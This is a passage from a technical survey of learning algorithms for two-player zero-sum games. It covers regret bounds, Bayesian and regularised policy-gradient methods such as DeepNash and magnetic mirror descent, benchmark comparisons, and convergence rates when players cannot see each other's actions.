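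The resulting regret against the empirical Nash value is of order H^(3/2) S √(AK), whatever the opponent does. The dependence on K is the best possible, apart from logarithms. However, the number of guesses is about (HK)ˢ, or 10⁶⁷ in the example with ten states, so nobody could run the algorithm. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate is an open question. (Liu and colleagues also describe low regret against the best fixed strategy as well established when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin's lower bound contradicts this, and the earlier results concern the game's value.)

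### Bayesian learning with observed actions

Efficient methods with a √K rate already existed for learners that see the opponent's actions. These learners can estimate the game itself, which is generally impossible when the actions are hidden, no matter how many episodes the learner plays.

Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, gave a Bayesian method for games that never restart, where the aim is a high average payoff. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible transition rules and updates it after every move. It draws one set of rules from this distribution, computes the equilibrium strategy for them and plays it until it has seen some combination of state and actions twice as often as at the last draw, or has played this strategy for longer than the previous one. Then it draws again. Early draws vary widely,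 which makes the learner explore, and later ones settle near the true rules.

Over T rounds, the expected shortfall is of order √T against any opponent, compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier method. This guarantee requires that the learner can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, whatever fixed strategy the opponent uses. Otherwise the opponent could trap the learner in a bad state before it had learned to avoid one.

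*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* extends the approach to episodes and unknown payoffs, again with a √K rate against any opponent. Its bound is 37HS√(ABKH log(SABKH)). With ten states, five steps and two actions each, this falls below the largest possible loss only after about 15 million episodes. Unlike V-learning's bound, this one also grows with the number of action pairs. Both Bayesian guarantees are averages over games drawn from the learner's initial beliefs, so they don't cover every individual game.

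These methods require the learner to see the opponent's actions. The November result guarantees regret of at most order √K without them, so the remaining advantage of seeing them is mainly computational.

### Opponents who settle down

Many convergence papers prove rationality, which Bowling and Veloso define as convergence to a best response whenever the opponent settles on a stationary strategy. This is weaker than a guarantee against every opponent. Decentralised Q-learning satisfies an approximate form of rationality.

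Rationality does not protect a learner against an opponent who keeps changing strategy. Fictitious play is rational because the opponent's past move frequencies approach any strategy the opponent settles on. But in the one-shot example, a column player who predicted row's moves could make row lose 1 in every round. Rationality also does not limit how much the learner loses before it finds the best response.

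Low regret against every opponent would be a stronger guarantee than the game's value alone, since it would bring the learner's average payoff close to that of a best response whenever the opponent settled on a fixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always mixes equally earns the game's value on average but never learns to beat an opponent who always plays rock. The empirical Nash value covers both fixed opponents and all others. Liu and colleagues' February algorithm earns nearly a best response's payoff against a fixed opponent and nearly the game's value against any other.

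An opponent can also follow a fixed rule that depends on the history of the episode, which makes the rule non-stationary. Bai and colleagues show that learning a best response to such an opponent is as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, a program must find a hidden set of bits from unreliable reports of whether their sum is odd or even, and researchers believe no efficient method exists.

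## 2021 to 2026: regularised policy gradients in large games

A program that trains both players doesn't need a guarantee against every possible opponent, but the two strategies can keep changing in response to each other without converging. Neural fictitious self-play works around this by training a second network to store an average of past strategies. Since 2021, the most successful deep learning methods have instead penalised each player for moving away from a reference strategy, so that the current strategies converge without averaging.

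### From circles to spirals

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, first proved that "follow the regularised leader" methods can cycle in games with hidden information as well as in matrix games. They then changed the payoffs to break the cycle. In a matrix game where row uses strategy x and column uses strategy y, row's payoff for the pair (a, b) becomes

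r(a, b) − τ ln [ x(a) / x₀(a) ] + τ ln [ y(b) / y₀(b) ]

Here x₀ and y₀ are the reference strategies and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Row's payoff falls when row plays an action more often than its reference does, and rises when column does the same relative to its own reference. Column's payoff is the negative of row's, so the game stays zero-sum. On average, row's penalty is τ times the KL divergence between its strategy and its reference. If the reference is uniform, the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

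In the one-shot example with uniform references, the probabilities under multiplicative weights now change at these rates:

- p changes at p(1 − p) [ 5q − 2 − τ L(p) ]
- q changes at q(1 − q) [ 2 − 5p − τ L(q) ]

L(p) stands for ln(p/(1 − p)), which rises with p. Let p\* and q\* be the probabilities at which both brackets equal zero. Without the penalty, the sum of the two players' distances from equilibrium never changed, because their advantages cancelled. If we measure the same distances from (p\*, q\*), the payoffs still cancel, but the penalties do not. The sum changes at the rate

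−τ [ (p − p\*)(L(p) − L(p\*)) + (q − q\*)(L(q) − L(q\*)) ]

Both products are positive unless the players are already at (p\*, q\*), so the distance shrinks everywhere else. Perolat and colleagues prove that the excess distance falls exponentially, at a rate of at least τ in matrix games. When τ = 0.1, each lap close to the resting point cuts the distance by about 40%.

Play in rounds also spirals inwards if the steps are small enough relative to the penalty. In the table, both players start by tossing fair coins and use a step size of 0.5. The left half has no penalty and the right half has τ = 0.5.

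| Round | p, q without penalty | Distance from equilibrium | p, q with penalty | Distance from resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.141 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.454, 0.184 | 0.223 | 0.503, 0.300 | 0.096 |
| 8 | 0.104, 0.422 | 0.297 | 0.376, 0.378 | 0.073 |
| 12 | 0.608, 0.868 | 0.513 | 0.481, 0.426 | 0.056 |

### Getting back to the equilibrium

The resting point in this example is (0.449, 0.380), while the equilibrium is (0.4, 0.4). The resting point is the Nash distribution at temperature 0.5, with the same bias as smoothed fictitious play, and its Nash gap is 0.139. A weaker penalty would reduce the bias but also slow the spiral.

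One remedy is to lower τ during training. The other is to move the reference. Once the players have settled, their resting point becomes the new reference and they start again. This process can only stop at an equilibrium, where the penalty is zero and neither player has anything to gain by moving. With τ = 1 and a uniform first reference, the successive resting points are:

| Stage | p | q | Distance from equilibrium | Nash gap |
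|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.089 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.036 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.023 | 0.083 |

Each stage removes about 36% of the remaining distance. At τ = 0.1 a stage would remove about 92%, but the players would take longer to settle within it.

Perolat and colleagues prove that the resting points converge to an exact equilibrium if every equilibrium of the game is interior, and conjecture that they also converge in other games. The proof assumes that the players fully settle before each change of reference. With neural networks in Leduc poker, lowering τ from 1 to 0.05 gave a Nash gap of 0.10. Neural fictitious self-play's reported exploitability of 0.06 corresponds to a gap of 0.12, so the improvement was small, but the new method didn't need to store an average strategy. Training could diverge when they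 lowered τ too far, but moving the reference let them keep a strong penalty throughout.

### The opponent's probabilities in the payoff

The last term of the changed payoff contains y(b), the probability that column chose its action. In a one-shot game, row can ignore this term because it adds the same amount to both of row's actions. Over several moves, row can't ignore it, because row's action affects which situations column will face, and column's penalties there add to row's return. To calculate that return, row has to know how likely column was to make each of its moves, as well as which moves it made.

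Perolat and colleagues also give a version without the opponent's penalty. It divides the player's own penalty by the probability that the opponent and chance bring the game to the current situation, so it also needs the opponent's strategy. Self-play meets both requirements because one program holds both strategies, but a player learning against an unobserved opponent cannot meet either.

### DeepNash

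DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are, and there are about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements. Search methods from poker, which reason over every hand the opponent might hold, were impractical at this size.

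The program, DeepNash, repeats three steps, which the paper calls regularised Nash dynamics:

1. It changes the payoffs using the current reference strategy.
2. It trains on the changed game for a fixed number of steps, using neural replicator dynamics.
3. It makes the resulting strategy the new reference, and blends gradually from the old payoffs to the new ones.

The paper illustrates the process on a version of matching pennies. With τ = 0.2 and references that play heads 99.9% of the time, one player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3% at the first resting point, from which later stages start.

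DeepNash's network takes as input its own pieces, public information about both sides and the last 40 moves. The same network outputs the strategy and an estimate of the position's value, so neither uses the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. As described above, however, the payoffs used in training include the opponent's action probabilities, which DeepNash doesn't use during play.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website and reached third place in the site's rankings. It also won over 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. These results showed that a regularised method could reach expert level in a very large game without search, but not how close DeepNash was to equilibrium, because computing a best response to it was infeasible. The softmax left small probabilities on bad moves, so Perolat and colleagues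 removed low-probability actions late in training and during play, changes that their convergence theorem doesn't cover.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the penalty in the strategy update instead of the payoffs. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next strategy π to maximise

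Σ π(a) q(a) − τ KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

where q(a) is the value of action a, ρ is the reference, which they call the magnet, and η is the step size. The first and last terms alone give exponential weights. The middle term pulls the strategy towards the magnet. The solution is

π(a) ∝ [ π_old(a) × ρ(a)^(τη) × exp(η q(a)) ]^(1/(1 + τη))

Suppose the row player currently chooses each of its two actions with probability 0.5, the actions earn 0.5 and 0, and τ and η are both 0.5. With a uniform magnet, the update raises the probability of the first action to 0.550, whereas exponential weights would raise it to 0.562. Repeating the update with the magnet for both players gives the right half of the earlier table.

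The method settles because the exponent 1/(1 + τη), here 0.8, shrinks the influence of every past utility by a fifth in each round, whereas exponential weights keeps them all at full strength. After many rounds with a uniform magnet, the strategy is a softmax, at temperature τ, of an averaged utility history in which the latest round has 20% of the weight. In a matrix game, magnetic mirror descent is therefore smoothed fictitious play with a constant step size, except that the current strategy stores the history, which suits a neural network.

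The update uses only the player's own action values, its last strategy and a reference strategy, so a player can run it on its own returns without any term for the opponent. Sokota and colleagues contrast this with Perolat and colleagues' method, which the players can't run separately. A player that sees only the payoff of its chosen action still has to estimate the other actions' values, either with a critic or by dividing the payoff by the chosen action's probability.

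If both players in a zero-sum matrix game use the update with a small enough step size, their strategies converge exponentially fast to the resting point. In the example, the theorem allows a step size of at most 0.125 at τ = 0.5, so it does not guarantee convergence for the step of 0.5 in the table, although that step worked. The proof assumes exact action values. For games with several moves, it covers a version that uses the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, but not the simpler version that applies the formula separately at each information set. The simpler version nevertheless converged in the four small games tested. In Leduc poker it reached an exploitability of 0.08 in under 1,000 iterations, while Perolat and colleagues' method had taken about 200,000. It was also competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation, though not with the stronger variant CFR+.

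*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) presents a method that estimates values from sampled games without dividing by action probabilities. The paper proves that at least one of the strategies the method produces comes close to a regularised equilibrium. The method updates strategies more slowly at early decisions than at later ones, so that players can estimate the payoffs of later play before it shifts. This resembles the two-speed methods for stochastic games, except that the speed depends on a decision's depth in the game.

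### Did earlier comparisons use weak baselines?

Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks on two larger games and estimated exploitability by training a deep Q-network against each finished strategy. Magnetic mirror descent did much better than neural fictitious self-play and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. But the team had tuned its own method's penalty and step size and left the other methods at default settings.

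PPO has the same three ingredients as magnetic mirror descent. It raises expected return, usually includes an entropy bonus, and limits each update by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier work because researchers hadn't tuned it. To test this, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games far larger than Leduc poker, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

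| Game | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark hex, three by three | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark hex, three by three | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

In hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board and the other the left and right. The phantom and dark games hide each player's moves from the other. A player who tries to take an occupied cell discovers the opponent's piece there, then chooses again or, in the abrupt versions, loses the turn. These games are closer to having an unobserved opponent than poker is. But dark hex does not test mixing by the first player, because that player has a deterministic strategy that always wins.

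The study compared seven algorithms:

- Neural fictitious self-play represented fictitious play.
- PSRO represented the double oracle approach, in which each player repeatedly adds a best response to the equilibrium mixture of the strategies found so far.
- ESCHER represented counterfactual regret minimisation.
- Regularised Nash dynamics came from DeepNash.
- PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and magnetic mirror descent were the generic policy gradient methods.

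For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then retrained the best five settings with ten new seeds. In total, the 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

The three generic policy gradient methods did about equally well, and the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret did not outperform them. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in dark hex, but in all four board games at least half of its settings produced strategies with an exploitability of 0.98 or more, where 1 is the worst possible. Matches between the trained strategies gave a similar ranking.

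Tuning had a large effect on results. The policy gradient methods did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Running PPO with these defaults would therefore apply almost none of the entropy penalty that stops cycling.

The study's tabular results help explain the other methods' problems. After 512 iterations in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, exact fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.29, so it is slow here even without a neural network. A discounted form of counterfactual regret minimisation reached 0.0004 in the same number of iterations, so ESCHER's difficulty probably lies in its neural version of regret minimisation. ESCHER collects its training data with uniformly random play, which makes important situations hard to reach.

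Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are much alike. They tested only one variant from each family, although dozens exist, and a newer version of PSRO or fictitious self-play might do better. Most tuned settings stayed within a factor of eight of their defaults, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. The policy gradient methods also had an advantage, since their default entropy coefficient of 0.05 came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent in these kinds of games. The results are strong evidence that tuned PPO belongs in any comparison, but weaker evidence that the older approaches can't match it.

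### What the critics observe

In self-play, the critic can use information that a real player would never see. Rudolph and colleagues took their algorithms mainly from public code, and the design of that code determines what information each value estimate uses.

| Algorithm | What its value estimates read | Other information about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Neural fictitious self-play | Own information set | None |
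| PSRO | Own information set | Results of matches between saved strategies of both players |
| ESCHER | The full history, including what each player hides | None beyond that |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | Own information set | The opponent's action probabilities, in the payoffs |
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Own information set | None |

The most successful methods were thus among those that used the least information about the opponent. They still had an advantage over a player facing an unknown opponent, because each of the three trained one network to play both sides. That network learned from both players' experience, and its opponent always learned by the same rule.

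### Stratego and generals.io after DeepNash

A 2025 system by Sokota and colleagues surpassed DeepNash. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes the newer system as a superhuman Stratego player based on magnetic mirror descent. The system trains in self-play and also searches during play, so its results don't show how much the learning method alone contributes.

Generals.io is an online war game in which both players act in real time and see only part of the map. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that started by imitating recorded games and improved through self-play. Pure self-play made it too aggressive and easy to exploit. A version with added rewards for land, army and castles beat the pure self-play agent 71.9% of the time, and training against a population of opponents made it even more robust.

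A year later, in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped the extra rewards and trained an agent through self-play with a plain policy gradient, rewarding only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

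In their experiments, the network consistently played better with a moving average of its weights than with the latest weights. Averaging weights doesn't average strategies, as noted earlier, but a moving average mostly combines recent versions of one network, which are similar enough to avoid the worst distortions. The network played very well against people, but the match results don't show how much a dedicated exploiter could win against it.

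### NashDreamer and the need for joint actions

The methods so far learn from real games. Holeček and Lisý wanted to reduce the number of real games needed by learning a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and training the players on games it simulates.

A hidden opponent makes learning a world model much harder than learning action values. Row can use an action's average payoff without knowing which matrix entries produced it, but a world model must represent those entries to keep predicting correctly after the opponent changes strategy. Holeček and Lisý argue that learning the game's rules therefore requires both players' actions. They tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double whenever either player plays paper. A model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while one given only its own player's actions became less accurate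 with training than it had been at random initialisation.

NashDreamer's world model takes both players' actions and observations as input during training, and its critic also uses both players' information. Each strategy network uses only its own player's history, so the players don't need each other's information during play. The players can learn by regularised Nash dynamics, magnetic mirror descent or another policy gradient method.

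In phantom tic-tac-toe, NashDreamer with regularised Nash dynamics needed about a quarter as many real interactions to match the final exploitability of the same method without a world model. In Leduc poker it did worse at its standard settings, because the model couldn't properly tell apart the possible deals of private cards. For two larger games with simultaneous moves, Holeček and Lisý estimated the Nash gap by training PPO to exploit each finished strategy. This gives only a lower bound. The final averages were:

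| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, five by five |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| The same with NashDreamer | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| The same with NashDreamer | 0.168 | 1.169 |

In each game, the world model clearly helped one method and made little difference to the other. Regularised Nash dynamics did much better than magnetic mirror descent in Goofspiel, whereas magnetic mirror descent usually did better in the games Rudolph and colleagues studied. Holeček and Lisý used a single generic setting from that study for magnetic mirror descent, so tuning might narrow the gap. Even so, the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the game.

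### Mixing over continuous actions

A tennis player chooses where to serve from a continuous range, and may need to mix between two distant targets. Policy gradient methods for continuous actions usually draw the action from a single bell curve. If the equilibrium strategy is to choose −1 half the time and 1 the other half, no single bell curve approximates it well, because one centred between the two actions produces mostly actions near 0.

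Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, give each player several Gaussians (bell curves) and a probability of using each. A PPO-style update trains the probabilities, centres and widths together, with a penalty for straying from a reference mixture. They prove convergence only when each player has a single Gaussian. In that case, with a moving reference and a game that has a pure equilibrium and suitably curved payoffs, the Nash gap ends at no more than half the sum of two bounds on the payoffs' curvature, times the square of the smallest allowed width. If both bounds are 1 and that width is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.01.

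The method trains only through self-play in a simulator, and its strategy update doesn't include the opponent's action probabilities. In sequential games it did better than neural fictitious self-play. In the paper's main comparison, it matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. With longer training, however, PSRO came closer to equilibrium in some games because it kept adding strategies to its mixture.

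Kubíček and colleagues also spent four days training a player for no-limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are nearly continuous. Over 900,000 hands it won 13.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot, a strong poker program, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two were about equal. The player won heavily against a standard test opponent that looks for simple ways to exploit a strategy. That is encouraging, but this test can miss more complicated weaknesses.

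### From hidden cards to simultaneous moves

Many of these results come from games where players take turns but don't know the full position. In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) also count simultaneous moves as imperfect information, because hidden information and simultaneous moves both make the value of a decision depend on earlier choices.

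In Shapley's games this dependence lasts only one round, because both players then see the new state. A method that handles hidden cards over a whole game should therefore also handle a single local game, where the matrix-game theorems for the penalty apply directly.

The penalty stops the players cycling in a fixed game, but it doesn't keep the local games fixed. The theorems for sequential games depend on play ending after a limited number of moves, as it does in the poker, tic-tac-toe and hex games. They don't cover a discounted game whose states can recur indefinitely, as in the repeated example. A policy gradient method could combine the penalty with slowly changing values, but the experiments here don't test whether this is necessary.

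The results in Goofspiel, Battleship and generals.io are more direct evidence because players in these games act at the same time. These results support using regularised policy gradients for simultaneous moves in self-play. None of the experiments tested a learner against an opponent that follows an unrelated rule, and only a few of the methods could run in that setting without access to the opponent's strategy.

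## 2020 to 2026: how fast the strategies actually played converge

The theorems behind regularised self-play assume exact action values or access to the opponent's strategy, but a player that sees only its own payoffs has neither. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers worked out how quickly such a player's current strategy can approach an equilibrium, and how much of the delay comes from not seeing the opponent's actions.

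The average strategies of low-regret learners already get close to equilibrium quickly, but neural networks are hard to average, and the average doesn't describe how the learners play during training. In the one-shot example, two gradient learners that start with fair coins circle the equilibrium. The Nash gap of their average strategies shrinks towards zero, but the gap of their current strategies, which an opponent would face during training, stays between 0.28 and 0.60 indefinitely.

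### One player slower than the other

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gave the first bound on how much data independent policy gradient learners need in a zero-sum stochastic game. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs. The bound requires one player to learn much more slowly than the other, which Daskalakis and colleagues say is necessary.

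To see why unequal speeds help, suppose column in the one-shot example learns so fast that it always plays its best reply. When row's probability p of playing its first action is below 0.4, column plays its own first action, and row gains by raising p. When p is above 0.4, column plays its second action, and row gains by lowering p. Row's small steps therefore push p towards 0.4 from both sides, while column keeps switching between two pure strategies.

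The guarantee is one-sided in the same way. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* classifies it as convergence for only one player, and only on average over the rounds. A program that controls both players could train twice, swapping their roles the second time, but two players controlled separately would have to agree on which of them learns slowly.

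### Optimistic gradients

Players can also stop circling at equal speeds if each one forecasts where the other is heading. An optimistic gradient learner assumes that its next gradient will differ from the latest one by as much as the latest differed from the one before. It therefore steps along twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. In the one-shot example, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, this small change reverses the outcome:

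| Step | Distance from equilibrium, ordinary gradient | Distance from equilibrium, optimistic gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 0.345 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.539 | 0.020 |

In *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran an optimistic learner in every state and combined it with slowly changing state values. Both players follow the same rule without seeing each other's actions, and their strategies approach equilibrium at a known rate.

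However, a single payoff is too noisy to use as a gradient, so the players keep their strategies fixed for many rounds while they collect payoffs, then both update in every state at the same time. To choose the number of rounds, they have to know in advance how long play can take to get from one state to another.

### The first rates without coordination

In 2023 Cai, Luo and colleagues removed this coordination in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. Their method for matrix games resembles magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet whose pull fades. After round t, the player does the following:

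1. It divides the loss it just suffered by π(a) + t^(−3/8), where π(a) is the probability of the action it took, and enters zero for its other actions.
2. It adds an entropy term of strength t^(−1/8), which favours actions with low probability.
3. It takes an exponential-weights step of size t^(−5/8), keeping every probability above a tiny minimum.

The strategies follow the resting point of the regularised game, which moves towards the equilibrium as the entropy term weakens. After t rounds, the KL divergence between the resting point and the current strategies is of order t^(−1/4). The Nash gap grows with the square root of this divergence, so the divergence contributes a term of order t^(−1/8) to the gap, as does the bias from the entropy term. With high probability, the gap therefore falls at least as fast as t^(−1/8), ignoring logarithms. This rate is slow, and after a million rounds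 the entropy term still has a strength of 0.18.

For stochastic games, the player runs this method separately in each state, adding the discounted value of the next state to each payoff and updating the state values with even smaller steps. Some earlier entropy methods required the players to tell each other how random their strategies were. Cai and colleagues leave entropy out of the values, so the players don't have to communicate, and they learn from one continuous run of play.

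The resulting rate is t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any positive ν, so it can come close to t^(−1/9) without reaching it. A smaller ν improves the rate but makes the bound grow faster with L, an upper limit on the average time play takes to get from any state to any other. The bound contains L^(2+1/ν), so it grows as L³ at ν = 1, where the rate is t^(−1/10), and as L¹² at ν = 0.1, where the rate is t^(−1/9.1).

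When some states may be hard to reach, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which they call path convergence. It covers the Nash gap only in the local games at states the players visit, and assumes optimal play from the next state on. Adding V-learning's exploration bonus makes the average of these gaps shrink at a rate of t^(−1/10), without any assumption about the transitions between states. The players may still have poor strategies in states they rarely visit.

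### Why equal actions hide the game

Better algorithms could improve on t^(−1/8), but only up to a point. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, found the limit with a family of small games. The entries below are the probability that row loses the round to column:

| | Column plays first | Column plays second |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays first** | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| **Row plays second** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

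Row knows the size of ε but not its sign. In equilibrium, Column plays each action half the time, whatever ε is. Row plays its first action with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.588 if ε is 0.05 and 0.435 if ε is −0.05, so it has to learn the sign to play its equilibrium strategy.

Suppose column plays its first action with probability ½ + δ. Row then loses with these probabilities:

- ½ + δ/3 − 2δε with its first action
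- ½ − δ/3 with its second action

Only the first of these depends on ε, so row cannot learn which game it is in from its second action. Switching the sign of ε changes the first by 4δε. If column plays exactly its equilibrium strategy, δ is zero and row loses half the time with either action in both games, so row cannot tell the games apart, however long it plays.

Telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by a small amount Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the difference is 0.02, so row needs a few thousand rounds. With δ = 0.01, it needs a few hundred thousand. Each round in which row plays its first action adds evidence in proportion to (δε)², and row can identify the game only once these terms add up to some constant.

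Now suppose the strategies in use converge, with a Nash gap that falls as t^(−k). Because the gap is at least δ/3, δ must shrink at least as fast, up to a constant. For k below ½, the sum of δ² over T rounds is then at most of order T^(1−2k), and the smallest ε Row can detect is about T^(−(½−k)). If Row guesses the sign wrongly, it may be left with a gap of at least ε/2, so its gap can't reliably fall faster than T^(−(½−k)). Matching the assumed rate t^(−k) requires ½−k ≥ k, so k can be at most ¼.

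As column approaches its equilibrium, it removes the evidence row needs to find its own. After 100 million rounds at the best rate, the sum of δ² is about 20,000, enough for row to detect an ε of roughly 0.007. If column had played a pure strategy in every round, the sum would be 25 million and row could detect an ε of 0.0002. Column can play pure strategies when only the averages need to converge, because it can alternate between its two actions and still average one half. Averages can therefore converge at t^(−1/2).

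The argument holds even if row knows column's probabilities in every round, as long as row doesn't see which action column drew. The formal theorem also assumes that column's later strategies don't depend on its past draws. Otherwise, column could in principle signal those draws to row through its later play. Fiegel and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because column already knows its equilibrium strategy in these games, but real learners do update on their own actions.

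### Rare exploration and what counts as convergence

The limit of t^(−1/4) applies to the root mean square of the Nash gap. Fiegel and colleagues prove a weaker limit of t^(−1/3) for the expected gap, because rare, large departures from equilibrium affect an expectation less than a root mean square.

If the players stay close to equilibrium in most rounds but explore freely in round t with probability t^(−1/3), exploration adds about t^(−1/3) to the expected gap. Over T rounds they explore about T^(2/3) times, which is enough to detect an ε of about T^(−1/3). If the gap is squared before taking the expectation, the exploring rounds count for more, and the best exploration probability falls to t^(−1/2). That leaves only about √T exploring rounds and gives a rate of t^(−1/4).

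Fiegel and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that reaches both limits up to logarithmic factors. The players must explore in the same rounds, so they share a random number before they start. In the other rounds they play the average of the strategies they used while exploring, so a player who uses a neural network still has to compute an average. A second algorithm avoids averaging by adding an entropy term, but the players must fix the total number of rounds in advance, and the guarantee reaches the best rate only near the end.

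Some papers instead guarantee, with a probability of 99% for example, that the gap is small in all rounds at once. A single exploring round would violate this guarantee, so exploring rarely does not help, and the evidence argument again gives t^(−1/4). Guaranteeing a small gap with 99% probability in each round separately would be much easier, because players could explore in slightly under 1% of rounds, chosen with a shared random number, and reach t^(−1/2) in the rest.

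### A penalty that tames noisy payoffs

In April 2026, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues reached a convergence rate of t^(−1/4) that holds in every round at once, with high probability (*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*). Their players need no shared random number and don't have to fix the number of rounds in advance.

The main change is to replace entropy with the log barrier, a penalty equal to minus the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. The penalty rises steeply as any probability approaches zero, and it also changes how a player reacts to noisy payoffs. Suppose row takes an action that had probability 0.001 and suffers a loss of 1. Dividing the loss by the probability gives an estimated loss of 1,000. With a step size of 0.01, exponential weights would multiply the action's probability by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005,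 before rescaling. The log-barrier update instead raises the reciprocal of the probability from 1,000 to 1,010, so the probability falls by only about 1%. The percentage would be the same whatever the action's probability, because the division by π(a) cancels out.

The player combines this update with a pull towards uniform play that weakens as t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. The proof doesn't work out the constants, which Fiegel and colleagues expect to be large in theory and reasonable in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, derives from their proof that the gap grows with the square of the number of actions d. The number of rounds needed to reach a given gap then grows as d⁸, which is 256 for two actions and 100 million for ten.

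### When the players see each other's actions

Seeing the opponent's actions removes the obstacle in Fiegel and colleagues' games, because the row player can then average its payoffs separately for each pair of actions. When both players choose their first action, row loses with probability 2/3 − ε, so changing the sign of ε changes this probability by 2ε, however close column is to equilibrium. The evidence therefore grows in proportion to Tε², and row can detect an ε of about T^(−1/2).

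A general algorithm is harder to find than this suggests, because the players must play well in every round, even while they explore. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-by-three game in which both players' third actions are close to equilibrium. To measure how close, the players need payoffs from action pairs in which one of them uses its second action, but those pairs have a gap above 1. Mixing in some uniform play would provide these payoffs, but the paper's bound for that approach is only t^(−1/4).

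Their own algorithm, published in May 2026, works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, the players estimate the payoff matrix from the previous epoch's data, solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty on both strategies, and play the solution until the epoch ends. The barrier gives each action a probability roughly inversely proportional to how far its estimated payoff falls below the best action's. With a penalty strength of 0.01, an action estimated to be 0.5 worse than the best gets a probability of about 0.02, for an expected loss of about 0.01 per round. An action with twice that gap gets half the probability, so the expected loss is the same.

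With high probability, the gap in every round t is at most of order d²/√t. Hait and colleagues also ran the algorithm for ten million rounds on two security games, in which a mobile defender protects targets from attackers. The larger game had a 39 × 35 matrix. The algorithm ended with a smaller gap than four methods that do not use the opponent's actions, including those of Cai and colleagues and those from both groups of Fiegel's results. For most methods, the measured rate was close to the theoretical one, so cautious proofs alone do not explain the slow rates.

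In September 2026, Zhang reduced the bound to order √(d/t), which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. For ten actions, this cuts the number of rounds needed to reach a given gap by a factor of 1,000. The players no longer estimate the matrix, and each stores only a few numbers per action.

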